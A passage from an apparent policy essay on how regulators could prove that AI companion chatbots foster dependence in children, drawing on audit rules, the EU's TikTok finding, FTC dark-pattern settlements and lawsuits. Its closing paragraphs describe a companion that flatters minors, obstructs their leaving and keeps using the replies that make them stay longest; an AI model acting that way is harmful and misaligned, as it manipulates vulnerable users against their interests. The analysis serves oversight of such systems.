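Process duties are the easiest to audit. An auditor can confirm that a company wrote a risk assessment, tested its safeguards and linked the parental controls properly. In California, the auditor must also describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work. But those safeguards address the harms listed in the law, which don't include dependence, so a company could pass its audit without making children any less dependent. As Brinsa points out, a regulator can learn very little about what the chatbot said to a particular child from a policy against flattering children.

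Combining the last two approaches would be better than using either alone. A regulator could then use transcripts to check whether the process worked, and records of the process to check whether a bad transcript was an accident. California's rule on behaviours comes close to combining them, though it makes a case slower and more expensive than one in New York.

### How enforcers have proved similar cases

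The closest precedent for a case about dependence is the European Commission's action against TikTok. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommendation system breached the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks to minors. The Commission could therefore argue that TikTok had assessed and handled the risk badly, without identifying an addicted child.

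In a preliminary finding, which TikTok can contest, the Commission said that the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools. These indirect signs of compulsive use are more useful in a case like this than in a diagnosis, because the Commission claims only that TikTok should have investigated a pattern among millions of users.

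Cases about dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, have mostly concerned money. In 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million to settle FTC allegations that confusing buttons in its game Fortnite led players to buy things by accident. The FTC pointed to more than a million complaints and to employees who had raised concerns. In 2025, Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement over allegations that it enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. Some of the internal documents the FTC obtained called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

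Those cases are good models for proving that a companion obstructs users who want to leave. Complaints, internal documents and the steps needed to exit would all be relevant. The cases are less helpful for proving dependence, because an unwanted charge appears on a bank statement and the customer can say she never wanted it, while Nora may say she wanted all three of her hours.

Private lawsuits show how much work it takes to prove harm to one person. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's lawsuit over the addictive design of their apps. The jury heard weeks of evidence, some of it about her mental health and family, and Meta argued that difficulties at home explained her problems. A provider would likewise argue that Nora's loneliness and her quarrel with her mother explained hers. A regulator could not repeat such a trial for every dependent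 user.

State attorneys general are also using general consumer law against chatbot companies. According to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, Kentucky's attorney general brought the first state suit against a companion company. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. These laws can cover adults, whom the newer statutes mostly leave out, but a state still has to identify an unfair or deceptive practice.

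In a case like Nora's, it would probably be most useful for a regulator to ask the provider for figures on how often minors say they are leaving, how the companion replies, and how much longer the minors stay after each kind of reply. The provider can calculate these from its logs. If it has already done so and continued to use the replies that make minors stay longest, the regulator would have strong evidence of manipulation without having to decide whether Nora is dependent.
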